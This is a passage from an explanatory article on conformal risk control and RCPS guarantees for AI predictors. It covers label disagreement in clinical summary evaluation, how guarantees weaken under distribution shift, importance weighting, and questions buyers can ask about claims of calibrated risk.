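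Neither guarantee covers errors in the labels. Two clinicians relabelled 15 of the dialogues. The mean share of missed omissions was 3.3 per cent by GPT-5's labels, 6.7 per cent by one clinician's and 21.0 per cent by the other's. Fifteen documents are too few for a firm estimate, but the clinicians clearly disagreed about what the summary should have included, and choosing a smaller δ would not resolve the disagreement. Another test removed hallucination labels from calibration sentences that the scoring model rated as supported. On a private collection of hospital discharge summaries, this raised the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination from 12.8 to 27.1 per cent.

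### What happens when the data change

Suppose the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and future cases come from another, at total variation distance d. If losses lie between 0 and B, this shift can raise the mean loss at any fixed threshold by at most Bd. Both guarantees therefore still hold with the tolerance raised from α to α + Bd. CRC keeps the average risk below that level, and RCPS keeps the deployed risk below it with probability at least 1 − δ.

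The bound by Angelopoulos and colleagues described earlier also lets each calibration case have its own distribution, but it adds up the distances for all n cases. With 1,000 cases, d = 0.01, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the direct argument gives a bound of 0.11, while theirs is 10.1, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

A small rise in the risk can make failure almost certain. Ramos and colleagues consider a model that predicts a number with normally distributed errors and reports an interval around it. If the spread of the errors grows by 10 per cent after calibration, the miss rate rises from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent. The table shows how often the miss rate then exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, calculated with their formula. The binomial bound has δ = 0.1.

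| Rule | Calibration cases | Exceedance frequency, no change | Exceedance frequency, errors 10% wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 100 | 45.1% | 83% |
| RCPS, exact binomial | 100 | 5.8% | 29% |
| CRC | 1,000 | 48.5% | over 99.9% |
| RCPS, exact binomial | 1,000 | 9.2% | 98% |

When future cases are harder than the calibration cases, a high-probability method such as RCPS can fail more often as the calibration set grows. Its safety margin covers sampling error, so it shrinks with more data, while the effect of the harder cases stays the same. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* reports that, in an artificial classification task with this kind of shift, RCPS exceeded its tolerance in 5.7 per cent of trials with 10 calibration cases and in all trials with 250.

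A wide margin can also make a threshold look more portable than it is. *CARE* moved omission thresholds between its five collections without recalibration, and the mean risk stayed within 0.15 for 19 of 20 pairs. The original omission thresholds had left a wider margin than the hallucination thresholds. When the researchers calibrated the hallucination thresholds on the shorter private discharge documents and tested them on the longer ones, 17.5 per cent of documents had an unflagged hallucination, compared with 12.7 per cent for a random split.

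If only the mix of inputs changes, and the user knows how, CRC can correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each calibration loss by how much more common that kind of input is among future cases. The imaginary worst case gets the new patient's weight. Suppose that tumour images 3, 6 and 9 came from an old scanner, which produced a third of the images in the calibration population but will produce half of the future ones. Those images get weight 2 and the others weight 1, since only the ratio matters. At λ = 0.7, the CRC figure for a new patient on the old scanner is

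(0.20 + 2 × 0.75 + 2 × 1) / (12 + 2) = 0.264

where 0.20 and 0.75 are the summed losses of the two groups. For a patient on the newer scanner it is 0.208. Both are above the tolerance of 0.2, so λ̂ rises from 0.7 to 0.9 for everyone.

This restores only the average guarantee. To control the exceedance frequency as well, *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* applies the same weights to the random widths in Snell and Griffiths' rule and rescales them to sum to one. Unequal weights make the result more variable, as if there were fewer cases. The effective number of cases is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the nine images, this is 144/18 = 8.

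In the experiments, the weight estimates came from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The table shows how often each rule exceeded a tolerance of 0.1. The target was at most 5 per cent for every rule except weighted CRC.

| Rule | Artificial regression | Images of clothing | Wealth estimates from satellite images, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and Griffiths, unweighted | 92.3% | 100% | 29.0% |
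| RCPS, unweighted | 85.2% | 100% | 26.4% |
| CRC, weighted | 42.8% | 45.0% | 18.7% |
| Snell and Griffiths, weighted | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.6% |

Weighted CRC kept its mean risk below the tolerance of 0.1 in all three tasks, but in two of them more than 40 per cent of calibrations had a risk above it. The weighted form of Snell and Griffiths' rule exceeded the tolerance much less often. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* extends the rule's Bayesian guarantee to unequal weights, but the stated probability then need not match the share of calibrations that stay within the tolerance. In the regression task, the weighted rule exceeded the tolerance in 6.7 per cent of trials even with the true weights.

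Wrong weights are a bigger danger. When the classifier for the clothing images was given less informative inputs, the exceedance frequency rose from 6.5 to 28.0 per cent, but the effective number of cases did not indicate a problem. Weighting the inputs also cannot help if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, for example if a new kind of tumour looks like healthy tissue, and only new labelled cases can reveal such a change.

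### Questions to ask about "calibrated to 5% risk"

- What counts as a loss, and who labelled the errors? A 5 per cent chance of any error in a document is much stricter than missing 5 per cent of the errors.
- Is the 5 per cent an average over calibration sets, or a limit that holds with a stated probability? If the claim mentions no failure probability, it is probably an average, and the chance that this system's risk is above 5 per cent may be close to one half.
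- How many independent cases went into the calibration? With 19, the fewest CRC can use at this tolerance, the miss rate is above 10 per cent after 14 per cent of calibrations. With 999, it practically never is. Ten images of one patient may count as one case.
- How are the losses spread over people? *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) warns that coverage can differ substantially between subpopulations when the overall guarantee holds, and develops guarantees between an overall average and one for each individual. A buyer can at least ask for the risk in the groups that matter and for the mean loss over the worst tenth of cases.
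- Did the vendor calibrate at this site, or does every customer share one threshold?
- Where and when did the calibration cases arise, and what has changed since? If the vendor reweighted them, how did it estimate the weights?
- Has anyone tested this exact threshold on new labelled cases from this site? If 59 independent cases contain no miss, the site can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. Such a test measures the deployed predictor directly, whichever method set its threshold.
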